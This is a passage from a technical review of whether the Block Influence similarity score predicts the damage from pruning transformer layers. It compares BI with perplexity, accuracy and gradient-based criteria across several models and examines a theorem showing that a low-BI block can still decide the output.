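Several papers on training had already derived parts of this pattern. *ResiDual* (2023) proved that with independent random updates of equal size, the change in the normalized hidden state from one layer to the next shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the layer number. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that a layer would need an update of length about √L to overwrite what L earlier layers had written.

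*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) goes further and concludes that blocks near the output affect it much less than earlier blocks do, because the stream has grown while their updates have not. This does not follow in the equal-updates case. The first update makes up the whole stream when the first block writes it, but once the later blocks have added theirs, it accounts for 1/32 of the stream's squared length, the same share as the last update. Early blocks in a real model also influence the output through the cascade, but a block's similarity score does not measure that influence.

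Real updates vary in length and are not at right angles. According to *SiameseNorm* (2026), hidden states in pre-norm models grow near-exponentially, which forces deep layers to learn ever larger outputs to keep a meaningful share of the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the length of each layer's update relative to the stream and found that it was fairly constant through the first half of the network, then dropped markedly around the middle, especially for attention. If all updates were equally long, their relative length would fall fastest at the start, with no break in the middle. Accumulation alone therefore does not explain the drop, and deep layers in such models do add less relative to the stream.

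*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* suggests that weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training runs, may prevent deep blocks from compensating for the longer stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that a block that receives a normalized copy of the stream cannot detect the stream's length for a particular token. It can match that length only on average, so its update will be too short relative to unusually long hidden states.

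Some developers see this as a fault in the architecture and try to repair it. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi team calls the shrinking share of each layer "dilution" and replaces the plain sum with Attention Residuals, a weighted combination of earlier outputs. Their 93-layer model Kimi K3 uses this design. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how the model combines up to nine weighted vectors before each attention and feed-forward sublayer: the embedding, summaries of completed groups of layers, and the sum within the current group. The claim that deep blocks nearly return their input depends on a plain sum that keeps growing, so it would need new evidence in such a model.

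### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the equal-updates case as a reference for real models. They compare the hidden states at different layers with CKA (centered kernel alignment), which measures whether two layers arrange a set of texts in the same relative positions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale. With ϱ(k) as the average CKA between layers k apart, they define the effective depth of a model with L layers as

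D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ϱ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L−1.

D_eff equals L if the layers' hidden states are all unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. If the updates are equally large and uncorrelated, the CKA between layer i and a later layer j is i/j. The formula then gives a D_eff of 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 at any depth. A 32-layer model whose layers all contributed something different would have an effective depth of 1.94.

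Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, Qwen3.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on 10,000 passages of web text. Fifteen were 21% to 44% below the reference. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, was about 18% above it, but fell below it when they corrected for the very long hidden states at the first token. Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, had an effective depth of only 1.34.

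Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model wastes nearly all its layers. Accumulation alone keeps the effective depth below 2. They also ran the same architectures with random weights and found similar ratios of effective depth to number of layers, all within 0.018 of the trained models' ratios. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 0.046 with trained weights and 0.035 with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing that could be redundant, so strong similarity between its layers cannot be a sign of learned redundancy.

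The remaining gap to the reference comes mostly from updates that resemble one another. When Gahtan and colleagues adjusted the reference for the measured sizes of the updates and for the initial hidden state, all sixteen models were still below it, but all were above it once the adjustment also included the measured similarities between updates. The updates are less diverse than in the ideal case, which is some evidence of overlap. But two similar updates may both be necessary, for instance if the model's computation depends on their combined length.

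A small experiment suggests that high similarity may be necessary for successful training. Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on Shakespeare's text and multiplied the incoming stream by a factor γ before adding each part's output. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.75 barely changed the ratio of effective depth to number of layers, which went from 0.094 to 0.092. At 0.25 the ratio rose to 0.268, but the model learned no more than how common each character was. The experiment used one small model and few random seeds, so it shows only a possible conflict between varied hidden states and stable training.

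BI can still be useful for pruning. Gahtan and colleagues compared it with their own score, the change in effective depth when a layer is missing, by skipping layers in the order each score gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping four layers raised perplexity from 4.6 to 10.0 with BI and to 34,625 with their score. They conclude that BI is the better tool for choosing layers and that effective depth describes only the model as a whole. However, this comparison is weak evidence for BI because the other ranking was so poor. In a further test on eight models, none stayed within 10% of its original perplexity after losing the four layers with the lowest BI, including the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. By that standard, far fewer layers are redundant than the MMLU results suggest.

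### Differences between model families

The Qwen models that Gromov and colleagues tested tolerated the least pruning and had an unusual similarity pattern, with "islands" of high similarity among shallow blocks. They thought this pattern likely explained the early drop in accuracy. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined such patterns in newer models by computing the cosine between the hidden states entering every pair of blocks, not just neighbours. They use "locality" to mean that similar hidden states lie close together in depth, which is unrelated to the sense in which BI is a local measure.

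Similarity faded quickly with distance in Llama-3.1-8B and more slowly in the Qwen3 models, where even distant blocks received fairly similar inputs. Yun and colleagues summarize the pattern as the negative base-2 logarithm of the average similarity. Converted back, the averages are as follows, together with perplexity before and after pruning without healing:

| Model | Average similarity of all pairs | Blocks removed | Intact perplexity | Removed by BI | Removed by Yun and colleagues' method |
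|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 7 of 32 | 8.50 | 67.21 | 41.95 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.52 | 7 of 32 | 14.34 | 30.02 | 24.82 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.53 | 11 of 40 | 13.85 | 357.93 | 50.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 7 of 36 | 13.69 | 262.67 | 27.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 11 of 40 | 12.14 | 276.50 | 37.44 |

If 32 hidden states were built by adding updates of equal size at right angles to each other, their average similarity would be about 0.67, higher than in any of these models. Gahtan and colleagues found that most of their models were more redundant than this case, but they used CKA on hidden states averaged over whole passages, so the two results are not directly comparable.

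Yun and colleagues caution that high similarity does not necessarily mean that two layers perform the same function. Their method still uses similarity as a signal, but it groups blocks with similar inputs into clusters and spreads the first removals across the clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B it removed blocks 10 and 22 to 27. In Qwen3-8B it removed blocks 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32, and perplexity was about a ninth of that with BI. Average accuracy on nine question-answering benchmarks differed much less, at 56.65% against 51.50% with BI for Qwen3-8B and 57.21% against 57.10% for Llama-3.1-8B.

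## How well the score predicts the damage from removal

BI can guide pruning only if removing a low-scoring block does less harm than removing a high-scoring one. Researchers have tested this by removing single blocks and sets of blocks, and the results depend heavily on how they measured the damage.

### What counts as damage

How important a block is depends on the task, the dataset and the measure of performance. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows how much the measure can matter. The paper studies Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model with 24 layers. Six use ordinary attention, and 18 use linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Average scores on five benchmarks were almost the same after removing all 18 linear-attention layers (0.202) as after removing 18 random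 layers (0.199). Perplexity, which was 7.6 in the intact model, differed widely, rising to about 268,000 after the first cut and to an average of 1.75 million after the random ones. The benchmarks missed this difference because their scores had already fallen about as low as they could.

A single trial can also distort an average. Removing six random layers raised perplexity to 41,154 on average across five trials, but one of those trials removed the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four kept the first layer and averaged 350, less than the 625 that resulted from removing the six ordinary attention layers.

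Hinostroza and colleagues measure damage by their relevance score, which is the share of its advantage over guessing that a model loses when a block is removed. In LLaMA-3-8B, using about 500 examples gave almost the same split between relevant and irrelevant blocks as using 3,000.

Other output-based criteria need no questions with known answers. The simplest is the rise in perplexity on a calibration text when the block is removed. *FinerCut* (2024), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions. By this criterion, a removal counts as harmless if the predictions stay the same, whether or not they were right.

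Taylor estimates score a block without removing it. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, and the block's score is the sum of the absolute values of these products over all its weights. This approximation works for small changes, but deleting a whole block is usually not a small change.

### Single blocks

Hinostroza and colleagues compared BI with the change in accuracy after removing one block at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. They left out the first two and last two blocks of each model, which were clear outliers and easy to recognize as important. They tested the remaining 28 blocks of each model on ten datasets: four text collections, including web pages and computer code, and six question-answering benchmarks.

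The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. They are negative because removing a block with a higher BI tended to reduce accuracy more, as expected of a measure of importance. But a linear fit on BI explains only about 21% of the variation in damage in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo (the squares of the correlations).

The design of the test probably keeps these numbers low. The test leaves out some blocks that BI handles well, such as the last block, which has a high BI and does a lot of damage when removed. It also pools ten datasets. The damage from removing a block varies between datasets but its BI hardly changes, so even a BI that perfectly predicted each block's average damage would leave much of the variation unexplained. Still, an engineer choosing which middle blocks to cut for a given task would have the same difficulty predicting the damage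 from BI.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that BI gave a block the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking of 28 blocks would give a block the wrong rank 96.4% of the time. In 840 cases, BI gave the exact rank about 52 times, compared with 30 expected by chance. The researchers count 53.6% of cases as substantial errors, but give no corresponding figure for a random ranking. The correlations are therefore more informative than either percentage.

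The most striking error is for block 16 of OLMo, which has one of the lowest BI scores in the model, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, accuracy fell to chance. In Pythia, BI assigned almost no influence to blocks 17 to 31 on any dataset, although removing some of them clearly reduced accuracy. Underrating a block is worse for pruning than overrating it, because an engineer who removes an underrated block may break the model, while overrating a block leads the engineer to keep something the model could have done without.

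Perplexity and BI rank single blocks differently by how dispensable they are. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2025) lists two removal orders for each of four models, one given by BI and the other by removing each block alone and measuring perplexity. Each model has 32 blocks, numbered from 0.

| Model | First eight by BI | First eight by perplexity | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 26, 25, 24, 27, 23, 22, 28, 30 | 10, 12, 13, 11, 8, 9, 14, 15 | 0 |
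| Llama-2-7B | 27, 25, 26, 28, 29, 24, 23, 22 | 11, 12, 8, 9, 10, 6, 24, 25 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25, 26, 27, 24, 28, 23, 22, 29 | 10, 8, 9, 11, 26, 25, 12, 22 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25, 26, 24, 27, 23, 28, 22, 29 | 10, 9, 11, 8, 26, 25, 12, 24 | 3 |

The eight blocks that BI would remove first and the eight that perplexity would remove first have two in common on average, which is no more than chance would predict for two selections of eight from 32. Both measures do keep the first few blocks and the very last one. The safest single removals in these models, judged by perplexity, are around block 10, well before the deep blocks that BI selects.

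### Sets of blocks

Choosing a set of blocks by their individual scores assumes that the damage from removing each block adds up. If it does, the set with the lowest total score is the best one to remove. Sieberling and colleagues tested this by removing random sets of blocks from Llama-3-8B, always keeping the first two and last two. For each set, they compared the average cosine similarity across its blocks, measured in the intact model, with the perplexity after removing the set. The relationship weakened considerably as the sets grew from 8 to 10 and 12 blocks.

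They ran a similar test with perplexity, removing each block of a set separately and averaging the resulting perplexities. This average predicted the effect of removing the whole set well for sets of two blocks, but less well for sets of four and six. Output-based scores therefore also lose accuracy as more blocks are removed. The two tests used sets of different sizes, so they can't be used to determine which score predicts better.

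In one case, removing more of Llama-3-8B improved it. Sieberling and colleagues started with a pruned version that had a perplexity of 188.01 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they removed further parts, perplexity fell to 24.39. A method that gives each part a positive importance and adds these up could not predict this, because removing further parts always increases its predicted damage.

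Their own method searches directly for good sets of parts to remove. It starts from a random set, repeatedly swaps a few removed parts for kept ones, and accepts a swap if it brings the pruned model's predictions closer to the intact model's. To check the method, they measured all 8,008 ways to remove six pairs of neighboring blocks from Llama-3-8B. The search found the best combination after testing 56. In larger experiments, it often removed blocks on either side of the middle and left the central ones in place. It never removed the first two blocks, but it sometimes removed the last one, which Gromov and colleagues had advised always keeping.

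The next table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 with a quarter of each model removed and no healing. The perplexity criterion measures the damage from removing each block on its own, then removes the blocks with the least damage without recomputing the scores.

| Model | Intact | BI | Cosine across a group of blocks | Perplexity criterion | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.21 | 23.41 | 16.60 | 13.86 | 9.15 |
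| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.82 | 43.26 | 33.75 | 14.94 | 8.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.54 | 5,527.54 | 5,519.95 | 16.59 | 13.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.61 | 4,278.39 | 4,278.39 | 20.41 | 11.59 |

The search has a small advantage because it can remove attention and feed-forward networks separately. When Sieberling and colleagues restricted it to whole blocks in Mistral, perplexity was 9.46 instead of 8.66, still far lower than with any other method. The perplexity criterion also fails when half of Mistral is removed. Perplexity was then 5,242, compared with 2,423 for BI, and neither model was usable.

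In the two Llama-3 models, the damage from removing blocks by BI rises suddenly. Perplexity in Llama-3-8B was a tolerable 13.21 with four blocks (an eighth) removed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 58.43 over three collections of text with seven removed, but with eight removed, perplexity was above 5,500. The texts differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase. In the order given by Sieberling and colleagues, block 29 is the eighth block removed, so the model may still work without blocks 22 to 28 but not if block 29 is removed too.

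*SimDiff* reports a similar collapse in the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over eight benchmarks. The intact model scored 62.77.

| Blocks removed | BI | Cosine plus squared size of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.48 | 56.62 |
| 6 | 52.75 | 53.02 |
| 8 | 36.81 | 49.01 |
| 10 | 39.21 | 43.36 |
| 12 | 38.68 | 38.77 |

BI does about as well as the score in the right-hand column until six blocks have been removed, then drops 16 points with the next two. The right-hand column shows one of two versions of the paper's own score, which combines cosine similarity with the size of the change. Mistral-7B-v0.3 behaved similarly, and its perplexity reached 1,833 after 12 blocks were removed using BI. Llama-2-13B was much more stable, with a perplexity of 34.71 after losing 12 of its 40 blocks.

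*SimDiff* suggests that BI fails because it ignores the size of a block's change, and perhaps because it is sensitive to noise, but the results do not settle this. The paper chooses how heavily to weight cosine against size by pruning the model at different settings and measuring perplexity on WikiText-2. Its score therefore uses information about the model's output, which may explain part of the improvement. The added size term also did not always help. With 12 blocks removed from Mistral, perplexity was 47.7 using one version of the score and 1,130.8 using the other.

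### BI against other criteria

Accuracy results give much weaker support for basing the criterion on the model's output than perplexity results do. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *BlockPruner*, pruned between a fifth and a quarter of each of six models and measured the models' average accuracy on five benchmarks. With perplexity as the criterion, they tried removing attention and feed-forward parts separately in one shot, removing whole blocks iteratively, and removing the separate parts iteratively, which is their full method.

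| Model | BI, one-shot | Perplexity, parts, one-shot | Perplexity, blocks, iterative | Perplexity, parts, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.18 | 55.89 | 58.63 | 60.17 |
| Llama2-13B | 62.60 | 58.58 | 62.91 | 64.53 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 50.88 | 38.81 | 54.76 | 56.08 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 58.50 | 55.95 | 58.22 | 59.47 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 53.26 | 37.72 | 52.66 | 54.71 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 44.72 | 40.80 | 60.10 | 60.45 |

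One-shot perplexity did worse than BI in all six models, even though it allowed a choice between smaller parts. Zhong and colleagues think this is because perplexity depends on how the model's parts interact, so a ranking made on the intact model becomes outdated as parts are removed.

The fairest comparison is between BI and iterative perplexity, both used to remove whole blocks. Their results are within one point in four of the six models, although the perplexity run on Baichuan2-13B removed slightly more. Pruning by perplexity led by about four points in Baichuan2-7B and by 15 in Qwen1.5-14B, which BI damaged so badly that the model's WikiText-2 perplexity was 1,237. BI is thus about as good as perplexity on most of these models, but it risks an occasional collapse. When Zhong and colleagues used BI in their iterative procedure, it sometimes matched perplexity for small cuts but did much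 worse for larger ones.

Other papers also found cases where perplexity was a poor guide to accuracy. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that pruning guided by perplexity did worse on downstream tasks. In *SimDiff*, with a fifth of Mistral removed, BI kept an average accuracy of 49.31, compared with 46.81 for a perplexity criterion and 34.26 for SLEB, an iterative output-based method. This comparison is less secure because *SimDiff* reports a perplexity of 67.41 on WikiText-2 for the perplexity criterion, while Sieberling and colleagues measured only 14.94 for the same kind of criterion after a larger cut to the same model. The two papers must have differed in their implementation or calibration text.

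Hinostroza and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They removed 25% of LLaMA-3-8B with each criterion, recomputing scores after every step and not healing the model, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks. The intact model averaged 70.0. They tested three calibration sets: each benchmark's own training questions, a mixture of questions from all eight, and C4, a large collection of web text.

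| Criterion | Each task's own questions | Mixture of all eight | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI | 59.5 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 | 50.2 |
| Perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| Taylor estimate | 52.4 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| Cosine similarity of final outputs | 57.6 | 56.2 | 59.2 |
| Difference in length of final outputs | 59.5 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| Divergence between predictions | 57.4 | 55.4 | 57.6 |

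In the first column, the models pruned by accuracy keep nearly all of their performance, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the pruned model beat the intact one. This criterion has a great advantage because it uses the same kind of questions as the test, along with their answers. BI uses no answers, yet it comes second, tied with one other criterion and ahead of perplexity. In Mistral-7B, the averages were 67.0 for accuracy, 58.0 for BI and 57.3 for perplexity.

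Much of accuracy's lead comes from recomputing it after each removal. When Hinostroza and colleagues scored the blocks of LLaMA-3-8B only once, the average was 60.6 with accuracy and 59.9 with BI. So measuring the damage from each single removal was hardly better for choosing eight blocks than comparing hidden states. This agrees with the tests on random sets, in which single-block scores became less useful as more blocks were removed.

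With C4 as the calibration set, BI performs best of all the criteria and accuracy performs worst. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between predicting web text and answering benchmark questions. The accuracy score may also be noisy on web text because it depends only on whether the model predicts the last token of each passage correctly, while BI averages over every token.

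When layers are pruned by accuracy on a single benchmark, the result depends on which benchmark is used. The average score across all eight benchmarks ranged from 56.3 when pruning used PIQA, which tests physical common sense, to 63.2 when it used ARC-Easy, which contains easy science questions. Pruning by BI gave an average near 60 with every calibration set tested.

To beat BI, a criterion based on the output therefore has to measure the right property of that output. Perplexity is the better criterion when the aim is low perplexity, and accuracy is better when the calibration questions resemble the intended task. BI is tailored to neither, so it loses to a well-matched criterion but often beats a poorly matched one.

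BI's success on LLaMA-3-8B here is puzzling, because Sieberling and colleagues found that removing a quarter of the same model by BI made it useless, and *SimDiff* found the same for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Recomputing the scores cannot fully explain the difference, because the one-shot version also did well. The calibration texts differed, and when several blocks have nearly equal scores, a different text could change which one is removed last. If one of those blocks is critical, as block 29 appears to be, a tiny difference in BI could determine whether the pruned model works.

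In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared importance scores with simple rules that require no score, using robot-control models. One of these models, π0.5, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They removed some of its 18 language blocks, fine-tuned the rest and measured how often the model completed the simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. The intact model succeeded 91.7% of the time after the same training.

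| Criterion | 9 blocks removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateProbe | 94.0 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Taylor estimate | 94.2 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| BI | 90.2 | 89.4 | 81.9 |
| Perplexity | 89.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| Fixed rule | 93.3 | – | 91.0 |

GateProbe is the method that Sun and colleagues propose. It imagines multiplying a block's update by a factor that is 1 in the intact model and 0 if the block is gone, and calculates how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in that factor. For one input, the result is the absolute value of the inner product

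⟨∂L/∂h_(l+1), f_l(h_l)⟩.

The first vector is the gradient of the loss at the block's output, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a change there, and the second is the block's update. GateProbe uses the same local change as BI but weights it by its effect on the loss. It was clearly better than BI at every level of pruning.

The fixed rules also did better than BI. The rule for removing nine blocks was to remove every other block, and the rule for removing 16 was to keep only the first and the last. With 16 blocks removed, the fixed rule beat BI by nine points. These results show which blocks the model can learn to work without, which may differ from the blocks whose removal does the least damage at first. The tasks also require little from the language blocks, since the instructions are short and follow set patterns. Even so, a successful cut based on BI is weak evidence for the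 score if a rule that ignores the blocks' behavior does better.

### Healing

For small cuts, healing removes most of the difference between BI and accuracy. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned versions of LLaMA-3-8B on the training questions of each benchmark. They rescaled the results so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

| Share removed | Accuracy | BI | Random blocks |
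|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | – |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

After a quarter of the model was removed and the rest healed, average scores were 73.2% when blocks were chosen by accuracy, 72.6% by BI and 62.7% at random. On MMLU, random removal scored 34.6%, compared with 58.8% for BI. Hinostroza and colleagues call even random removal competitive at this level, but their detailed results are less favorable to it. A reasonable choice of blocks still matters after healing, although BI and accuracy work about equally well for choosing them.

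After healing, the models pruned by accuracy and by BI scored higher than the intact model's average of 70.0% because they had been trained on the benchmarks' own questions and the intact model had not. Hinostroza and colleagues also used the test questions to pick the best of ten rounds of training, which somewhat inflates all the healed results. Both problems affect the comparison between criteria less than the comparison with the intact model.

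With half of the model removed, pruning by accuracy beats pruning by BI by 11 points. Almost half of that gap comes from MMLU, where, even after healing by fine-tuning, the model pruned by BI scored only 26.1%, about the same as guessing, while the one pruned by accuracy scored 55.5%. With three quarters removed, all three methods leave so little ability that the choice of method hardly matters.

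### Cost

Speed is the main argument for BI. In timings by Hinostroza and colleagues, BI took about 9 minutes, while accuracy and perplexity each took 4.6 hours. The Taylor estimate took 10.4 hours, even though it needs only one forward and one backward pass per text.

These hours come mostly from large calibration sets and from recomputing the scores after every removal. When Sieberling and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-2-7B using a single consumer graphics card, BI took 44 seconds and one-shot perplexity took 8 minutes. Their search took 44 minutes, a third as long as iterative perplexity pruning. BI is much faster, but the better methods still take less than an hour for a model of this size.

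The difference matters more for larger models. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of LLaMA-3-70B, using accuracy to choose what to remove, would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two H100 processors, depending on the calibration set. Their experiments and the other comparisons of criteria described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters and did not include mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. It is therefore uncertain whether the same criteria would work best for larger models or mixture-of-experts models.

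Speed is a weaker argument for BI in interpretability research. To measure how much a model depends on each block, researchers can remove each one separately from the full model, without repeating the process on ever shorter models. The 8 minutes that one-shot perplexity took are enough to measure every block in a 32-block model.

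## Why a block that changes little can still decide the output

BI predicts damage so loosely partly because of how it is calculated. The BI of block l depends only on h_l and h_(l+1). Earlier blocks affect it by producing h_l, but later blocks have no effect, so replacing all their weights with random numbers would not change block l's BI on the same text.

The damage from removing block l depends on the later blocks. Let G be everything after block l. The intact model then outputs G(h_(l+1)), and the model without block l outputs G(h_l). The same pair of hidden states can give nearly equal outputs with one G and very different outputs with another, so BI alone cannot determine the damage. It can still correlate with damage in trained models, because training adjusts all the blocks together.

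### The factor missing from BI

If the update is small, the change in the output is approximately

G(h_(l+1)) − G(h_l) ≈ G′ · f_l(h_l).

G′ is the derivative of G at h_(l+1), a matrix that gives the sensitivity of every output to every entry of the hidden state. By the chain rule, it is a product with one matrix for each later block:

G′ = W · J_(L−1) ⋯ J_(l+2) · J_(l+1), where J_k = I + ∂f_k/∂h_k.

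W is the derivative of the final step, which turns the last hidden state into token scores. The identity matrix I appears because the residual stream carries any change past block k unaltered. The other term describes how block k's update responds to that change.

BI depends only on the length and angle of f_l(h_l) relative to the input, and contains no information about G′. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) makes the same division when it analyzes the removal of some of a model's feed-forward networks, separating the error made in each layer from an operator that describes how later layers amplify or weaken that error.

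*EfficientXpert* (2025) illustrates the effect with two matrices. The first turns an input into (30, 12), and the second turns that into (216, 132). Setting one weight of the first matrix to zero lowers the 30 by 6, and setting a different weight to zero lowers the 12 by 6. Either way, the squared error after the first matrix is 36. After the second matrix, it is 1,152 in the first case and 2,340 in the second, because the second matrix amplifies changes to the second number more.

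### A transformer in which the lowest BI belongs to the most important block

Hinostroza and colleagues prove a theorem about this gap for decoder-only transformers, the type used for most language models. Their Theorem 1 states that for any set of distinct, labeled texts and any small positive number ε, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly but gets every label wrong if one particular intermediate block is removed. That block has a BI of exactly ε, lower than that of any other block.

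The proof builds on a simpler result, Theorem 2, which has only two classes and leaves the choice of labels open. Its hidden states have three entries. The first entry is the score for class 0, the second is the score for class 1, and the model picks the class with the higher score. The third entry has no effect on the answer. Every text belongs to class 0, every token has the embedding (0, δ, 0), and attention adds nothing. Call the three blocks A, B and C:

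- A adds a large number M to the third entry.
- B adds δ to the first entry.
- C multiplies the first entry by M + 1 and subtracts M from the third.

With δ = 1 and M = 10, the hidden states are as follows.

| Stage | Hidden state | BI of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | – |
| After A | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| After B | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| After C | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

The intact model scores class 0 at 11 and class 1 at 1, so it answers correctly. Without B, block C receives (0, 1, 10). Multiplying the first entry has no effect because it is 0, so C outputs (0, 1, 0) and the model picks class 1 for every text. Increasing M makes the BI of B arbitrarily small. At M = 100 it is about 0.00005, and removing B still reverses every answer.

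The first-order formula is exact here. The derivative of C multiplies a change in the first entry by 11, so B's update of (1, 0, 0) becomes (11, 0, 0), which is the difference between the final states with and without B.

Hinostroza and colleagues give two reasons. First, later blocks magnify a small change in a "snowball effect". Second, some entries of the hidden state are irrelevant to the answer, so other blocks can get a high BI by making large changes there without contributing anything. The irrelevant entry also lowers the BI of block B, because B adds its update to a vector that block A has made ten times longer.

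A block with low BI can decide the output even without the snowball effect, if most of the hidden state's length lies in directions the output ignores. Suppose the embedding is (0, 0.5, 0) and C only subtracts 10 from the third entry, without multiplying anything. The final state is then (1, 0.5, 0), which is class 0. Without B, it is (0, 0.5, 0), which is class 1. The BI of B is still 0.005 and still the lowest of the three.

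Late layers in real models may work in this more direct way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten math word problems and measured how much later layers' updates and the final probabilities changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates, but it affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The paper concludes that layers in the second half make largely independent adjustments to the current prediction. Because it reports the largest change over all tokens and problems, the result may describe a few strongly affected tokens better than typical ones.

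### Errors in the published proof

The published proof has some errors, though none of them overturns the result. Each feed-forward network in it computes

ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. For A and B, the proof sets W₁ and W₂ to the identity matrix and assumes that only b₂ has an effect. In fact, the network would also add a copy of the hidden state to itself. The states would be (0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 10), (1, 4, 20) and (11, 4, 10). B would still have the lowest BI, at about 0.001, and removing it would still change the answer, but the BI of C would be only 0.28. Setting W₂ to zero in A and B gives the intended states.

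The formula for the cosine across C is also slightly wrong. With δ = 1 it should be (M + 2) / (√(M² + 2) · √((M + 1)² + 1)), which leaves the BI of C at 0.89. The theorem is stated for any positive ε, but a BI cannot exceed 2, and in this construction the BI of B stays below 0.3.

Normalization poses a more serious problem. Hinostroza and colleagues argue that it does no harm because all tokens have the same hidden state at a given depth, so the learned scale and shift of each normalization step can undo its effect exactly. This is true of the intact model, but removing B changes the vector that the next normalization step receives, and a scale and shift chosen for the old vector do not restore the new one.

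Whether this matters depends on the type and position of the normalization. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. If it comes after each whole block, as the proof assumes, removing B still changes the answer. The same is true of RMSNorm, which most recent models use. RMSNorm only rescales the vector, so a first entry of zero stays zero.

The argument fails if a LayerNorm with the same scale for every entry comes just before C's feed-forward network. Without B, the normalized first entry is then 0.54 instead of 0. C multiplies this by 10 and adds 5.4 to the score of class 0, so the answer stays correct. The construction works again if C ignores values below a threshold of, say, 0.6 and multiplies the remainder by 25. Theorem 2 therefore still holds in this setting, but it needs different weights from the published ones.

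The proof of Theorem 1 extends the construction to any number of classes. It treats each text as a single token and stores its label in the embedding. B copies the label to the entries that the output uses, and C magnifies it there while adding a weaker signal for a wrong class. Without B, only the weaker signal remains. If the number of classes is odd, this signal gives the middle class its correct label, and Hinostroza and colleagues note that one has to reassign the labels to avoid this.

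### What the theorem proves

The theorem shows that for any BI threshold, however strict, there is a transformer with a block that scores below it but whose removal ruins the model. No threshold can therefore guarantee low damage for all transformers.

Guaranteeing a small effect on the output would require a further assumption about the later blocks. If they amplify any change by at most a factor of K, the output changes by at most K times the length of the update. BI does not include K, and it does not limit the length of the update either, because it ignores changes in the hidden state's length. A useful K is also hard to find. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) point out in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* that worst-case estimates for the separate parts of a deep network typically multiply to far more than 10 billion.

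The theorem doesn't establish how often low-BI blocks are essential in trained models, since its weights are set by hand and its transformer only looks up memorized labels. Hinostroza and colleagues regard block 16 of OLMo, which has low BI but causes severe damage when removed, as a real example of the snowball effect. They infer this from the damage and do not trace the change through the later blocks, so the output could also depend directly on that block's update.

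### Large updates with little effect

The same example shows that a block with a high BI isn't necessarily important. Of the three blocks, A turns the hidden state the most, with a BI of 0.90. Removing it changes the final state from (11, 1, 0) to (11, 1, −10), but the class scores are still 11 and 1, so the answer stays the same.

It is harder to show that trained blocks write large updates that later blocks ignore. The closest evidence is in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), which computes the matrices J_k for three models and multiplies them together. It summarizes each product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the effect on the final hidden state.

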